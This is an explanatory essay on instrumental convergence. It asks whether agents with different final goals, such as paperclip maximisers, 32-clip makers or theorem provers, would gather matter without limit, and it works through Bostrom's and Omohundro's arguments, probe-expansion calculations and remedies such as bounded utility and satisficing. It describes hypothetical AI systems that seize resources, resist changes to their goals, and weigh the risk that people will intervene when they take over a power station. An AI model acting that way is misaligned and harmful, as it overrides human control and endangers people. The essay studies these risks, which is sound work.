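# Instrumental convergence toward resource acquisition: do different final goals lead to gathering matter on a grand scale?

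## Final goals, resources and the convergence thesis

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying in existence and gathering resources, because those goals are useful for almost anything. An agent here is anything that chooses actions for the results it expects from them, which includes people and might include computer programs. The philosopher Gallow summarizes the thesis in *Instrumental Divergence* as the claim that a wide range of ends have common means. If the thesis holds, an observer could predict a fair amount about a very capable agent without knowing its final goal. The most dramatic of these predictions is that almost any such agent would gather matter and energy without limit, first from its home planet and then from other star systems.

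### Final and instrumental goals

A woman buys a plane ticket to visit her brother in Lisbon. Seeing her brother is a final goal, something she wants for its own sake. Having the ticket is an instrumental goal, since she wants it only to get to Lisbon. If her brother turns up at her door before she leaves, she no longer needs the ticket, though she can still want the refund.

An agent can gather resources without an inborn desire for them, though the convergence thesis is commonly misread as saying otherwise. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend), imagines someone who notices that every passenger on a plane has bought a ticket and concludes that people who fly must have an inborn love of buying tickets. In fact, the passengers bought tickets because they wanted to be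 somewhere else. Similarly, an agent needs only a goal that resources would serve and some way of finding that out. A program might work out that it gets more done when it runs on more computers, or it might simply repeat whatever it was doing when extra computing power last brought success, without understanding the connection.

Instrumental convergence occurs when many final goals share a means. In *Instrumental Convergence*, from the If Anyone Builds It online supplement to their book on AI risk, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare it to drivers who have different destinations but nearly all have to stop for fuel.

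### What counts as a resource

A resource is something an agent can use for many purposes. A concert ticket has one use, while money has many, but only where somebody will accept it. Matter and energy are more general than money because an agent can obtain them without a willing seller, and every physical act requires them, whatever its purpose. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a ten-minute presentation from March 2008, lists space, time, free energy and matter as basic resources. Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can still do work. A bath at room temperature holds plenty of energy, but almost none of it could run an engine.

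Thinking also uses physical resources. In *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, Reilly and Lloyd (2025) measure what computation physically requires in terms of time, energy, free energy and entropy (roughly, disorder), and they apply the same measures to electronic computers, living things and black holes. So an agent with a purely intellectual goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, uses the same basic resources as an agent that wants to build bridges. Computing power therefore belongs on the list of resources too, as one that an agent makes from the others. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) classes money, energy and computing power as all-purpose resources, on the grounds that having more of them makes an agent more effective at achieving whatever goals it sets itself.

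An agent can't stockpile time as it can other resources. It gets more time only by lasting longer or starting sooner, or in a sense by thinking faster.

How many goals a resource can serve also depends on what its owner knows how to do with it. A medieval smith could not have used uranium ore as fuel. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Bostrom (2012) includes this condition when he says that time, space, matter and free energy could serve almost any goal "with mature technology". An agent with such technology could use extra matter to run its own mind faster and for longer, to create living things or simulated civilisations, or to build backups and defences.

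### From Minsky to Bostrom

Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the artificial intelligence laboratory at MIT, seems to have been among the first to see the idea, before it had a name, although the accounts are second-hand. In the best-known version, people ask a machine to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and the machine turns all the matter in the solar system into computers to help with the proof, killing everyone in the process. Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* describes the story as "possibly" originating with Minsky.

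Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology whose doctoral committee Minsky chaired, has a firmer memory. In a passage that Longterm Wiki reproduces, he recalls a conversation from about 1990 in which Minsky remarked that for an infant, the enormous task of learning a language is a subgoal of getting a drink of water, and that a machine built to play chess might likewise come to treat converting the universe's resources into computers as a subgoal. The infant example is more instructive because it is an ordinary case in which the means is vastly bigger than the end, so we can't judge how much an agent will do to achieve a goal by how modest the goal is.

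In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an AI system with a harmless goal could still be harmful. He identified several "drives" that he expected in sufficiently advanced systems of any design: to improve themselves, to protect their goals from alteration, to protect themselves, and to acquire resources and use them efficiently. By "drive" he meant a tendency that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted", rather than an urge like hunger.

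Omohundro's standard example is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the robot needs computers to run its algorithms and would benefit from money for chess books and tutors. It therefore acquires subgoals of getting computing power and money, and its chess goal gives it no reason not to break into computers or rob banks to get them. It benefits from acquiring resources early, because it can use them for longer and keep others from using them first. Since most resources are in space, Omohundro expected such systems to try to go there.

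The argument assumes that the agent is rational in the economist's sense. Such an agent has a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes it prefers, and it chooses the action with the highest expected number. Omohundro thinks advanced systems would come to behave this way because any other way of choosing wastes resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel and never ending up better off by his own standards. A system able to rewrite itself would notice such flaws and remove them.

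Bostrom is less sure about this step. He points out that an agent that does not expect to meet anyone who would exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping some of them, and saves the effort of repairing them. This doubt does not undermine the case for resource gathering, which requires only an agent that is fairly good at getting what it wants. But a proof about perfect utility maximisers applies to real systems only to the extent that they resemble such maximisers.

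Bostrom gave the idea its usual name and standard wording in a 2012 paper. He wrote that attaining any of several instrumental values would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations, "implying that these instrumental values are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". He also objected to the word "drive", because it makes an instrumental goal sound like an emotional urge. For example, filling in a tax return is a fairly convergent goal for people in modern societies, since not doing so interferes with almost everything else they want, but nobody would call it a drive.

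The same paper contains a companion idea, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. If that is right, nobody can assume that a highly intelligent agent would drop a goal such as counting the grains of sand on a beach just because it is silly.

### Three claims

The word "implying" in Bostrom's sentence carries a lot of weight. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, takes the sentence apart at that point and finds two claims in it. He then adds a stronger one, which he thinks the argument for catastrophe from AI needs. For the gathering of resources, the three come out like this:

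- Resources help. For a wide range of final goals and situations, having more resources would raise the chances of achieving the goal.
- Agents pursue them. A wide range of intelligent agents are therefore likely to try to get more resources.
- Agents pursue them on a vast scale. They will go on gathering far beyond any ordinary need, to the limit of what they can reach.

Thorstad's own version of the strongest claim concerns whether agents would seek power to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity, which is a separate question from how much matter they would gather. An agent might strip every lifeless planet in the galaxy but leave the Earth alone, or it might rule the Earth without taking matter from other planets. The claim about vast scale is the one that matters for whether different goals lead agents to gather the same enormous amounts of matter.

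Hardly anyone disputes that resources help agents achieve their goals. Thorstad notes that many later authors define instrumental convergence by this claim alone, then assume or argue that agents will therefore pursue resources. That inference is less obvious, for at least two reasons.

A strategy can help achieve a goal and still be a poor choice. In Arbital's example, a $20,000 plane ticket to San Francisco would get you there, which beats staying at home, but a $400 ticket would get you there too. To show that agents will pursue a strategy, we have to show that it beats the alternatives, not just that it beats doing nothing. Narrow strategies are the most likely to fail this test. Some better way of getting resources will nearly always beat "dig up ore with pickaxes". "Get more resources" is much harder to beat because it leaves the method open, so the only alternative is to get none.

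The comparison can be put exactly. Write *U* for an agent's utility function and π for a policy, meaning a complete plan of action. A capable agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility:

π* = argmax E[*U* | π]

Let *X* be a class of policies, such as those that involve gathering more resources. *X* is convergent if π* falls inside *X* for most utility functions. Arbital sets "most" at 90 per cent, an admittedly arbitrary figure, and counts over utility functions that can be written as programs of 20 to 1,000 bits. This only defines convergence, and the claim that gathering resources meets the definition rests on what seems right "in an intuitive sense". The answer could well depend on how one counts goals. Mathematicians and philosophers have since built formal models to improve on intuition.

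The other reason is that agents usually want more than one thing. Money would help with most of what people want, but most people do not rob banks. Thorstad builds his main objection on this point. Arbital's article concedes that someone who treasures a particular oak tree will not cut it down for the wood, even if many other possible agents would. Convergence is a claim about what happens by default, and an unusual goal can be an exception.

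Showing that an agent would gather resources on a vast scale takes further argument, and Bostrom supplies some. He observes that people gather more than they need to stay alive, and that much of the surplus goes on status, friends and influence. He argues that lacking these social motives would not make a machine stop at some modest level, for two reasons. Advanced technology would give it uses for far more than one planet's worth of material, and would also make that material easy to obtain. The machine could use self-replicating probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves from whatever matter they find. Once the first probe succeeded, collecting the rest of an uninhabited universe would take little further effort, so even a slight benefit from the extra resources could justify it.

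Bostrom concludes that, for a superintelligent singleton, an extremely wide range of final goals would lead to "unlimited resource acquisition". Such an agent is far cleverer than any human and has no serious rival, so it can decide alone what happens. He allows that expansion may not be worthwhile for agents that cannot travel through space easily or that have competitors of similar strength. People who quote the thesis tend to omit these important conditions.

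The scope of a goal also matters. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's line "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead" shows that even an errand gives a machine a reason to survive, though only until the coffee arrives. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) uses the example to make this point, and expresses more concern about broadly scoped goals, whose subgoals would be much larger in scale and extend over much longer periods. The extreme case is an unbounded goal, one that can always be advanced further.

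According to Arbital's article, an agent will use every joule of energy it can get if, for every plan open to it, another plan uses one more joule and has higher expected utility. This condition is more demanding than it looks, because the other plan must still be better after accounting for the resources used to fetch the joule and any harm that fetching it does to other things the agent values. The goals of producing paperclips, diamonds or a flourishing civilisation all meet the condition, according to the article, but a task with a bounded goal and a built-in penalty for side effects does not.

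### Use, invest or store

An agent can do one of three things with a resource: use it by turning it into what the agent wants, invest it to get more, or store it unchanged for later. A farmer with a sack of grain, for example, can eat it, sow it or keep it in the barn.

Suppose a farmer has one sack of grain, and every sack she sows returns three a year later. If she cares only about the total amount of grain eaten by the end of the fourth year, and could live without eating in the meantime, she should sow everything each year for four years, then eat 81 sacks instead of one. Storing grain gains her nothing, and she loses some if there are rats in the barn. Storing can make sense if the fields are full, or if she expects the grain to be worth more to her later than it is now.

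Anyone watching the farm for the first three years would see a woman who never eats and whose fields keep growing. She would look the same as someone with a mania for grain, or a neighbour who wanted the 81 sacks to brew beer. If convergence is real, it should take roughly this form, with agents that have different goals behaving alike while they invest and differently once they start to use what they have. Arbital's article makes the same observation about diamonds and paperclips. The two products may have no chemical elements in common, but the best way of moving energy around to make them is probably much the same.

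An agent that wants resources only as a means to its goal has a reason to switch at some point from investing them to using them, but an agent that valued them for their own sake might never switch. Arbital's article notes that a paperclip maker with a separate desire to own matter might be tempted to hoard it when it should be making paperclips.

The following nine cases test all three claims. Most are kinds of final goal, one adds rivals, and one is the record of real AI agents. For each case, the questions are whether the agent gathers resources, how much it gathers, what stops it, and when it uses what it has. What stops it matters because two agents can stop at the same point for opposite reasons. An agent that stops because its goal is finished, or because the next star is not worth the trip, is evidence against the claim about vast scale, whereas that claim predicts an agent that stops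 only when the expansion of the universe has carried everything else out of reach.

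## Making as many paperclips as possible

Making as many paperclips as possible is about the simplest unbounded goal there is, because a machine could always make one more. Eliezer Yudkowsky mentioned a machine with this goal in a March 2003 post to the Extropians, a mailing list for enthusiasts of future technology. Bostrom used the same example in "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence", a paper he put online that summer. LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* credits Bostrom with the idea and Alignment Forum's *paperclip maximizer* credits Yudkowsky, but the two men may well have come up with it independently.

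Bostrom meant to show how a small mistake by well-meaning people could end in disaster. In his example, programmers design a machine's goal badly, and it turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories, without any ill will. He didn't expect this to happen with actual paperclips. According to the LessWrong Wiki, the example works well because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because paperclips, unlike curing cancer or winning wars, stir no strong feelings.

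Yudkowsky has since said that he had a different failure in mind. People give the machine one goal, but it internally develops another that looks arbitrary to humans, such as making tiny molecular squiggles. The difference is important for preventing the disaster, but it doesn't change how much matter the machine would gather.

### Why expansion pays

Bostrom made the core of the argument before he used the paperclip example. In March 1999, someone on the Extropians list doubted that a very advanced AI would care about anything "as prosaic as its supply of atoms". Bostrom asked why not in his reply, headed *RE: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*. He wrote that if the machine were better off with our atoms, "however slightly", we could all be dead unless somebody had made sure it was ethical.

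This reply has a gap, because a slight benefit doesn't justify fetching something if doing so uses more resources than it gains, and most of the universe is far away. Bostrom closed the gap in his 2012 paper with an argument about the resources needed to fetch distant matter.

Bostrom's argument assumes that the machine has mature technology. A present-day paperclip factory can't use a tonne of basalt, but his machine could turn it into paperclips or other things it needs, such as mirrors, computers or more machinery.

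A mining company spends about as much on its second mine as on its first, but with self-replicating probes, the machine at home only has to design and launch the first probe that works. If every probe then builds a copy of itself, and all of them keep doing so, 38 doublings produce more probes than the Milky Way has stars.

Taking another star system is worthwhile even for an agent that gains less and less from each extra unit of matter. The case is clearer for a paperclip maximiser, which values its trillionth paperclip as much as its first.

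The result would be a sphere of machinery growing at some fraction of the speed of light. Bostrom expects it to gather resources in spurts as its probes reach nearby planets and stars. The rate would then increase roughly in proportion to time as the probes fill the flat disc of the Milky Way, and later in proportion to the square of time as the sphere's surface expands among the galaxies. Eventually the rate would fall to zero.

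### The edge of the reachable universe

The space between clusters of galaxies is stretching, and the stretching is speeding up. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, works out what this means for a traveller. Let *a*(*t*) be the scale of the universe at time *t*, with *a* = 1 today. Measured in today's distances, the furthest that a beam of light leaving now can ever get is

*r* = *c* ∫ d*t* / *a*(*t*), from now to infinity, which is about 16.5 billion light years.

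The total is finite because, in the standard model of cosmology, cosmic distances will eventually double every 12 billion years. Each further 12 billion years of travel then adds half as much as the last, so the sum converges like 1 + ½ + ¼ + …

Ord estimates that this sphere contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5 per cent of those we can now observe. Real probes would reach fewer because they are slower than light. A probe that maintains a fraction *F* of light speed gets *F* times as far as light would, so it reaches *F*³ of the volume. At a tenth of light speed, that is one thousandth. The probe also needs energy to maintain its speed, because the expansion of space gradually slows anything that coasts.

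About three galaxies move out of reach every year, which is one part in 5 billion of the total. A clip maker that spent a thousand years improving its engines would lose almost nothing by the delay, and the better engines would probably more than make up for it. If it waited a billion years, it would lose about a fifth of the galaxies. Travelling at a steady fraction of light speed, it could reach half of the galaxies within its range in 30 billion years and 99 per cent in 100 billion. About 150 billion years from now, nothing will be able to cross from our Local Group of 55 galaxies to the next group. No outpost will be able to gather matter from other groups after that, but each can go on making clips from what it already holds.

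All this assumes that dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. The ratio of its pressure to its energy density, called *w*, is −1 if the density is constant. According to Ord, the number of reachable galaxies is still limited if *w* is between −1 and −⅓. If *w* is above −⅓, a probe could eventually pass any number of galaxies. If it is below −1, the expansion would tear apart galaxies, planets and finally atoms, leaving a paperclip maker much less time.

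Recent results from DESI, a survey that maps galaxies to trace the history of the universe's expansion, favour a changing *w* over a constant one. *DESI Dark Secrets* (2025) reports that the evidence reaches around three standard deviations when combined with other data, a discrepancy that chance alone would produce about once in 370 tries. Turyshev (2026), in *Dark Energy After DESI DR2*, calls the mismatch with the standard model mild and calculates how errors in the supernova measurements would bias the result.

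Taken literally, the best-fitting model has *w* rising to large positive values in the future, which would remove the limit. But *DESI Dark Secrets* treats that rise as an odd feature of the formula and explores physical models that match the measured expansion without it. Even without the limit, Ord doubts that the supply would be infinite, because most matter may have decayed before a probe could reach it, and the expanding sphere would eventually meet others like it.

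### How many clips

Suppose a paperclip weighs one gram. The Earth's mass is about 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms, and the Sun's is about 2 × 10³⁰ kilograms. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) gives the Milky Way 2.5 × 10¹¹ stars, and Ord gives the average star half the Sun's mass.

Ord estimates that the reachable universe has between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars, but the upper figure does not fit with the rest of his paper. At half a solar mass each, 10²³ stars would weigh 10⁵³ kilograms, which is his total for everything in the region, including the 69 per cent that is dark energy. Of the matter, 98 per cent is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to handle, or thin gas between the galaxies. The rest weighs a little under 10⁵¹ kilograms, about as much as 10²¹ stars, so the lower figure is the one to use. EA Forum reports a still lower estimate by Bostrom, of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ stars.

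| Source of matter | Mass in kg | Clips, if any matter will do | Clips, from existing iron only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 6 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁷ | 2 × 10²⁷ |
| Sun | 2 × 10³⁰ | 2 × 10³³ | 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Stars of the Milky Way | 2.5 × 10⁴¹ | 2.5 × 10⁴⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁴¹ |
| Stars of the reachable universe | 10⁵¹ | 10⁵⁴ | 10⁵¹ |

The last column is there because stars are nearly all hydrogen and helium. Iron makes up about a third of the Earth but only around a thousandth of the Sun, and the table assumes that other stars resemble the Sun. A clip maker that used only existing iron would therefore make about a thousandth as many clips almost everywhere except on rocky planets. It would still have reason to leave the Earth, since the Sun has about a thousand times as much iron. Fusing hydrogen all the way to iron also releases energy, and massive stars do it naturally, so a machine with good enough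 technology might eventually close much of the gap between the two figures.

A machine that maximizes only the number of clips would also make them as small as its definition of a clip allows. That would raise every number in the table without changing how much matter the machine gathers.

### Launching probes to other galaxies

Armstrong and Sandberg's paper is about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens when they have had so much time to spread. To sharpen the puzzle, they calculated what it would take for humanity to send probes to every galaxy it could reach. The same calculations apply to a machine that makes paperclips.

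They assume that people will eventually be able to copy anything found in nature, and that any task people can perform can be automated. They model the replicator, the part of the probe that copies itself, on an acorn, which can weigh as little as a gram yet uses sunlight, soil and air to build a large structure that produces more acorns. They allow 30 grams for a replicator with an AI and arms for handling material. Their upper limit is a 1980 design by Robert Freitas, which weighs 500 tonnes and takes 500 years to copy itself.

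The energy comes from the Sun by way of Mercury. Machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels on the surface, mine the planet, and throw the material into orbit, where it becomes mirrors that collect more sunlight and beam back power for more mining. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the collected energy is usable, that a tenth of this goes into lifting material, that half of Mercury makes suitable mirrors, and that each batch takes five years to process. Growth is exponential. Mercury is gone after 31 years, with most of it disappearing in the last four. (A clip maker that simply used up the planet's metal would get about 2 × 10²⁶ clips and have to find its mirrors elsewhere.)

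Fixed launchers, such as long magnetic guns, then fire the probes at up to 99 per cent of the speed of light. A probe has to carry a rocket only for braking when it arrives. Each one flies straight to its target galaxy, since the journey to a far galaxy differs from the journey to a near one mainly in how long the probe coasts. Once there, it builds its own collectors and sends probes to the surrounding stars. Armstrong and Sandberg work out three versions with different rockets:

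| Braking rocket | Speed, as share of light speed | Probe mass | Galaxies in range | Launch time, 30 g replicator | Launch time, 500 t replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 35 t | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 15 t | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2 hours 20 minutes | 4,390 years |

The launch time is how long the mirrors would have to collect the Sun's whole output to power all the launches, assuming the launchers waste half the energy. The six hours in the paper's title is the launch time for the fusion version. Even the fastest probes reach far fewer than Ord's 20 billion galaxies, because they coast and lose speed on the way, and because Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright galaxies.

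These figures let us check Bostrom's claim that expansion takes almost no resources. Two fission probes for one galaxy weigh 70 tonnes, the same as 70 million clips. An average reachable galaxy has enough matter in its stars for about 5 × 10⁴³ clips. Counting only the matter in the probes, the machine can expect to end up with more clips by launching them if it estimates the chance of success at better than about one in 10³⁶.

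### Doubts about the engineering

Armstrong and Sandberg consider dust and the efficiency of the rockets to be the weakest parts of their design. At 99 per cent of light speed, a grain of dust weighing about a billionth of a gram hits with the force of a grenade. The number of probes needed for one to arrive safely is

*R* = exp(*d* × *A* × *ρ*)

where *d* is the distance, *A* the cross-section of the probe and *ρ* the density of dangerous grains. For the furthest galaxies they get about 31, which they round up to 40. The exponential makes this number very sensitive. With ten times as much dust, the same journey would take some 700 trillion probes per galaxy. They conclude that with so much dust even leaving the Local Group would be problematic, which seems too gloomy by their own formula. Forty probes would still be enough for a galaxy a tenth as far away, at about 1.3 billion light years,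 and the copies built there could set out again.

The fission rocket has a similar weakness. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that it captures 90 per cent of the energy theoretically available, though they say current reactor designs could reach just over 50. At 50 per cent, their rocket equation gives a probe of roughly 3,500 tonnes instead of 35. The launches would then use two days of the Sun's output instead of half an hour's. That increase hardly matters, but the fleet would also need far more uranium-235 than Mercury is likely to contain. Armstrong and Sandberg reply to such worries that they left out several helpful effects, such as braking against the target galaxy's magnetic field, and that a builder short of some element could mine other planets.

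More fundamentally, it may not be possible to build a 30-gram machine that survives millions of years in space and then starts an industry from bare rock. Armstrong and Sandberg admit that it is much easier to show that a device is compatible with known physics than to say when or how people could make it. Ord, who is sympathetic to the project, says that keeping a craft working for so long would take very impressive engineering. The best reply is that the replicator need not be so light. In the right-hand column of the table, it is more than ten million times heavier, and the launches still take only thousands of years. Freitas's slow design would take 19,000 years to complete 38 rounds of copying, which is short compared with the journeys between galaxies.

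The empty sky might be evidence that such probes don't work. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes leaving at 99 per cent of light speed five billion years ago could have reached us by now from 388 million galaxies. Perhaps none have arrived because of some unknown limit on automation, speed or durability. They accept that this is possible, but point out that the limit would have to defeat every technology that any species ever invented. Intelligent life may instead be very rare, in which case the silence isn't evidence of how well the probes would work.

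These doubts matter more to whether a paperclip maximiser would succeed than to whether it would try. Even a one-in-a-million chance of success would be far above the break-even point of one in 10³⁶. A machine that simply maximises the expected number of clips would therefore launch the probes, unless it had a better use for the 70 tonnes.

### A goal that stays the same

Bostrom's argument depends on the goal staying fixed as well as on the absence of rivals. A probe that arrives in a distant galaxy with a slightly different goal, such as making staples, is no use to the machine that sent it. If the probe is beyond half the reachable distance, no signal from it could ever get home, so the sender would never find out that the goal had changed. Ord raises the same problem for human civilisations, whose values could drift so far over such long periods that something quite different replaces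 them.

Bostrom allows that an agent unsure of its own stability might refrain from developing technologies that threaten that stability. Self-copying probes seem to be a good example. If the machine expected most of its probes to abandon its goal and compete with it, it might do better not to send them.

The argument that a goal could survive is mostly about copying. In an email headed *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*, Yudkowsky answered a correspondent who thought parts of one mind, months out of step, would turn into different individuals, like twins who keep in touch by sailing ship. He accepted that such a mind could not remain human in the ordinary sense, but he saw no obviously insoluble problem for an artificial mind designed to be stable. He treated making lots of paperclips as a separate matter from staying human.

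In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, probes fly directly to their targets, so two or three generations of copies are enough to reach nearly every star. This leaves few occasions for errors to build up. They also estimate that a gram of diamond with its atoms arranged as a code could hold more than all the data in the human world, so a probe would have room for many spare copies of an instruction to make paperclips.

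## Making exactly 32 paperclips, and other goals that can be finished

A machine whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips needs about 32 grams of steel wire and a little power to bend it. A 33rd clip would not further its goal. If limited goals led machines to use limited resources, people could keep a machine from filling the reachable universe with paperclips by asking it for a fixed number.

Bostrom argues in a footnote to his 2012 paper that this may not work, because the machine can never be quite certain that it has succeeded. It might have miscounted, one clip might be too short, or its camera might be faulty. After making the 32 clips, it could use extra resources to test them all and replace any bad ones, then test them again and again. Each round would help slightly, though less than the one before, so the machine would keep testing and gathering resources for more tests.

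The argument holds only if gathering has "no relevant cost to the agent" and no other action offers higher expected utility. Retellings tend to leave these conditions out. In *Superintelligence 12*, a summary for an online reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book, the machine makes ten paperclips, after which becoming more certain is "always more valuable" than stopping.

### How much a check is worth

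Let the machine's utility be 1 if it has made 32 good clips and 0 if it hasn't, so that its expected utility is just its chance of success. Suppose the chance of error starts at 0.1 and each check cuts it tenfold. A check that takes the chance of error from 10⁻ⁿ to 10⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ then gains

10⁻ⁿ − 10⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ = 0.9 × 10⁻ⁿ

Now suppose that each check costs the machine one millionth of what success is worth.

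| Check | Chance of error before | Chance of error after | Gain | Worth a cost of 0.000001? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.009 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.0009 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0.00009 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.000001 | 0.000009 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.000001 | 0.0000001 | 0.0000009 | No |

The machine stops after five checks, when the chance that it has failed is one in a million. If checks have no downside, a sixth is also worthwhile, and so is every check after it.

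Even a tiny penalty for each check is enough to stop the machine. If the penalty is 10⁻³⁰ per check, the machine stops after 29 checks, which it could do in an afternoon with a ruler and a pair of scales. So it would gather matter without limit only if the penalty were exactly zero, at least if every check uses about the same resources.

That last assumption makes the machine's task look easier than it may be. Counting the clips again with the same faulty camera won't reveal the fault, so each tenfold improvement may need a new kind of instrument, or more computing power to think of mistakes the machine has missed. In an example from Arbital, a machine that wants to keep a single button pressed for as long as possible builds fortresses around the button and stores energy to maintain them. One more star's worth of mass and energy might raise its chance of success from 0.999 to 0.9999.

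Suppose the next improvement requires ten stars, and the one after that a hundred. If the machine's goal includes a penalty for each star used, equal to one millionth of the value of success, it uses eleven stars in total and then stops, because the penalty for the next hundred would be more than ten times the gain. If there is no penalty, it uses every star it can reach.

The button example also shows how much the wording of a goal matters. Keeping something as it is "for as long as possible" is a goal that can never be finished, and so is making 32 paperclips if the clips have to last. The word "exactly" doesn't make the goal safer, because a machine that wanted the universe to contain exactly 32 paperclips would have to destroy all the others and stop anyone from making more.

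### Where a cost could come from

Gallow points out that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so calling the loss of a galaxy a high or low cost already assumes something about the agent's desires. A machine that cares only about its 32 clips loses nothing it values when it dismantles a galaxy. Any reason to stop has to come from the clips, from something else it wants, or from a penalty that its designers add.

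*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) gives the mathematics of the costless case. Let Π₁ be the set of plans open to an agent now, and let Π₂ be a larger set that contains all of them plus some new ones. If the old plans keep their value and having the new ones costs nothing, then

sup *V*(π) over Π₂ ≥ sup *V*(π) over Π₁

where *V* is the expected value of a plan and "sup" means the best value that plans in the set can reach or approach. Extra options therefore can't make the best attainable result worse, but they needn't make it better. The result also leaves out the business of getting the extra options, which may take time, change the surroundings or provoke a response.

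The risk of provoking people could be a strong reason for the clip maker not to seize more resources. Suppose it has cut its chance of error to one in a million and would have to seize a power station to run another check. If there is one chance in a thousand that people would respond by breaking in and scrapping the clips, the seizure would add about a thousand times more risk than the check could remove. As the machine becomes surer of success, it should accept less risk to become surer still. The clip maximiser in the previous case, by contrast, would launch probes even with a one-in-a-million chance of success.

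This protects people only while they can threaten the clips and the machine can't safely remove the threat. A lifeless planet around another star has no such protection, because nobody would object to the machine using it.

Having other goals is a more familiar reason to stop checking. A man leaving for a holiday might go back once to check that he has locked the front door, but he also wants to catch his train, so he doesn't check it forty times. However, a second goal won't always have this effect. If the machine's second goal is to make 32 staples, it will finish those too, and can then divide the galaxy between checking clips and checking staples. If the second goal is to make as many staples as possible, making them will take priority over checking, but the machine will gather just as much matter. To gather less, it needs a goal that gathering matter would hinder, such as keeping the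 night sky as it is.

### A proof that may not exist

In a story attributed to Minsky, a theorem prover, a machine that searches for mathematical proofs, turns the solar system into computers while trying to settle the Riemann hypothesis. Its goal looks even easier to finish than making 32 paperclips, since one proof is enough.

If the machine can find a proof with a desktop computer, it has little reason to gather anything. A simple program can check a fully written-out proof line by line, which takes far less work than finding it. After that, the only remaining doubts are whether the hardware is faulty or the problem was misstated, and these have the same effect as doubts about the paperclips.

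The machine has a problem if it hasn't found a proof and doesn't know how long the search will take. It could list every possible proof in order of length and test each one. This will eventually find a proof if one exists, but otherwise the search never ends, and no general method can tell in every case whether a proof exists. For the Riemann hypothesis, a machine that would accept either a proof or a disproof has slightly better prospects, because if the hypothesis is false, some finite calculation will show it. The search would go on forever only if the hypothesis is true but can't be proved from the machine's axioms.

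More matter helps little with a blind search for a proof, because each extra bit of length doubles the number of candidates. The stars of the reachable universe weigh about 5 × 10²⁰ times as much as the Sun. Compared with using the Sun alone, a machine that turned them all into computers could search proofs about 69 bits longer in the same time, which is less than nine characters of ordinary text. A cleverer search might get much more out of the extra computers, but the machine can't predict how much without trying it.

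An unsolved problem can therefore justify gathering more resources than doubt about a finished job. Suppose that both machines work in stages, that each stage uses ten times the resources of the one before, and that the first stage uses resources worth 0.000001, where success is worth 1. The clip maker stops after three checks, because a fourth would use resources worth 0.001 to gain only 0.00009. Now suppose that the prover estimates a 2 per cent chance of finding a proof at each stage. If it finds none in five stages, it gives up, because the sixth would use resources worth 0.1. It has then used a hundred times as much as the clip maker. If it didn't count the resources it used as a loss, it would continue as long as it saw any chance of a proof.

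### Bounding the utility function

The most obvious remedy is to give the machine a bounded utility function, one that never exceeds some maximum. This stops it from pursuing tiny chances of enormous rewards. An agent whose utility is the number of clips it makes would prefer one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of making 10¹⁰¹ clips to a certain nine, because the gamble is worth ten clips on average. If it gave no value to clips beyond the ninth, it would take the nine.

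But the 32-clip machine already has a bounded utility function, with a maximum of 1, and it still has a reason to keep checking. More checking can make the good outcome more likely, even though the bound limits how good that outcome can be.

A bounded utility function doesn't even guarantee that the goal can be finished. One example is

*U* = *n* / (*n* + 1)

where *n* is the number of clips. It never reaches 1, so another clip always adds something. Nine clips score 0.9 and 99 score 0.99. If each clip costs a millionth, the machine stops at 999. If clips cost nothing, it behaves much like an ordinary clip maximiser, except that it avoids long shots. A sharp cut-off, with no credit at all after the 32nd clip, is what removes the reason to make more.

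### Satisficing

The economist Herbert Simon observed that people usually accept the first option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. He called this satisficing. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Stuart Armstrong, who calculated the probe launches with Sandberg, describes a machine that satisfices. It values each clip equally and its target is an expected total of nine, so once it is 90 per cent sure that it has made ten, it stops making clips and doesn't keep recounting them.

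The endless checking stops if the 32-clip machine accepts any chance of success of at least 0.999. It then checks twice and has no reason to check a third time, even if checking uses no resources.

Armstrong's worry is about how the machine reaches its target in the first place. An agent that always takes the best action for a goal *U* will do at least as well by that goal as one that sometimes settles for less:

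E[*U*, if a maximiser of *U* exists] ≥ E[*U*, if a satisficer of *U* exists]

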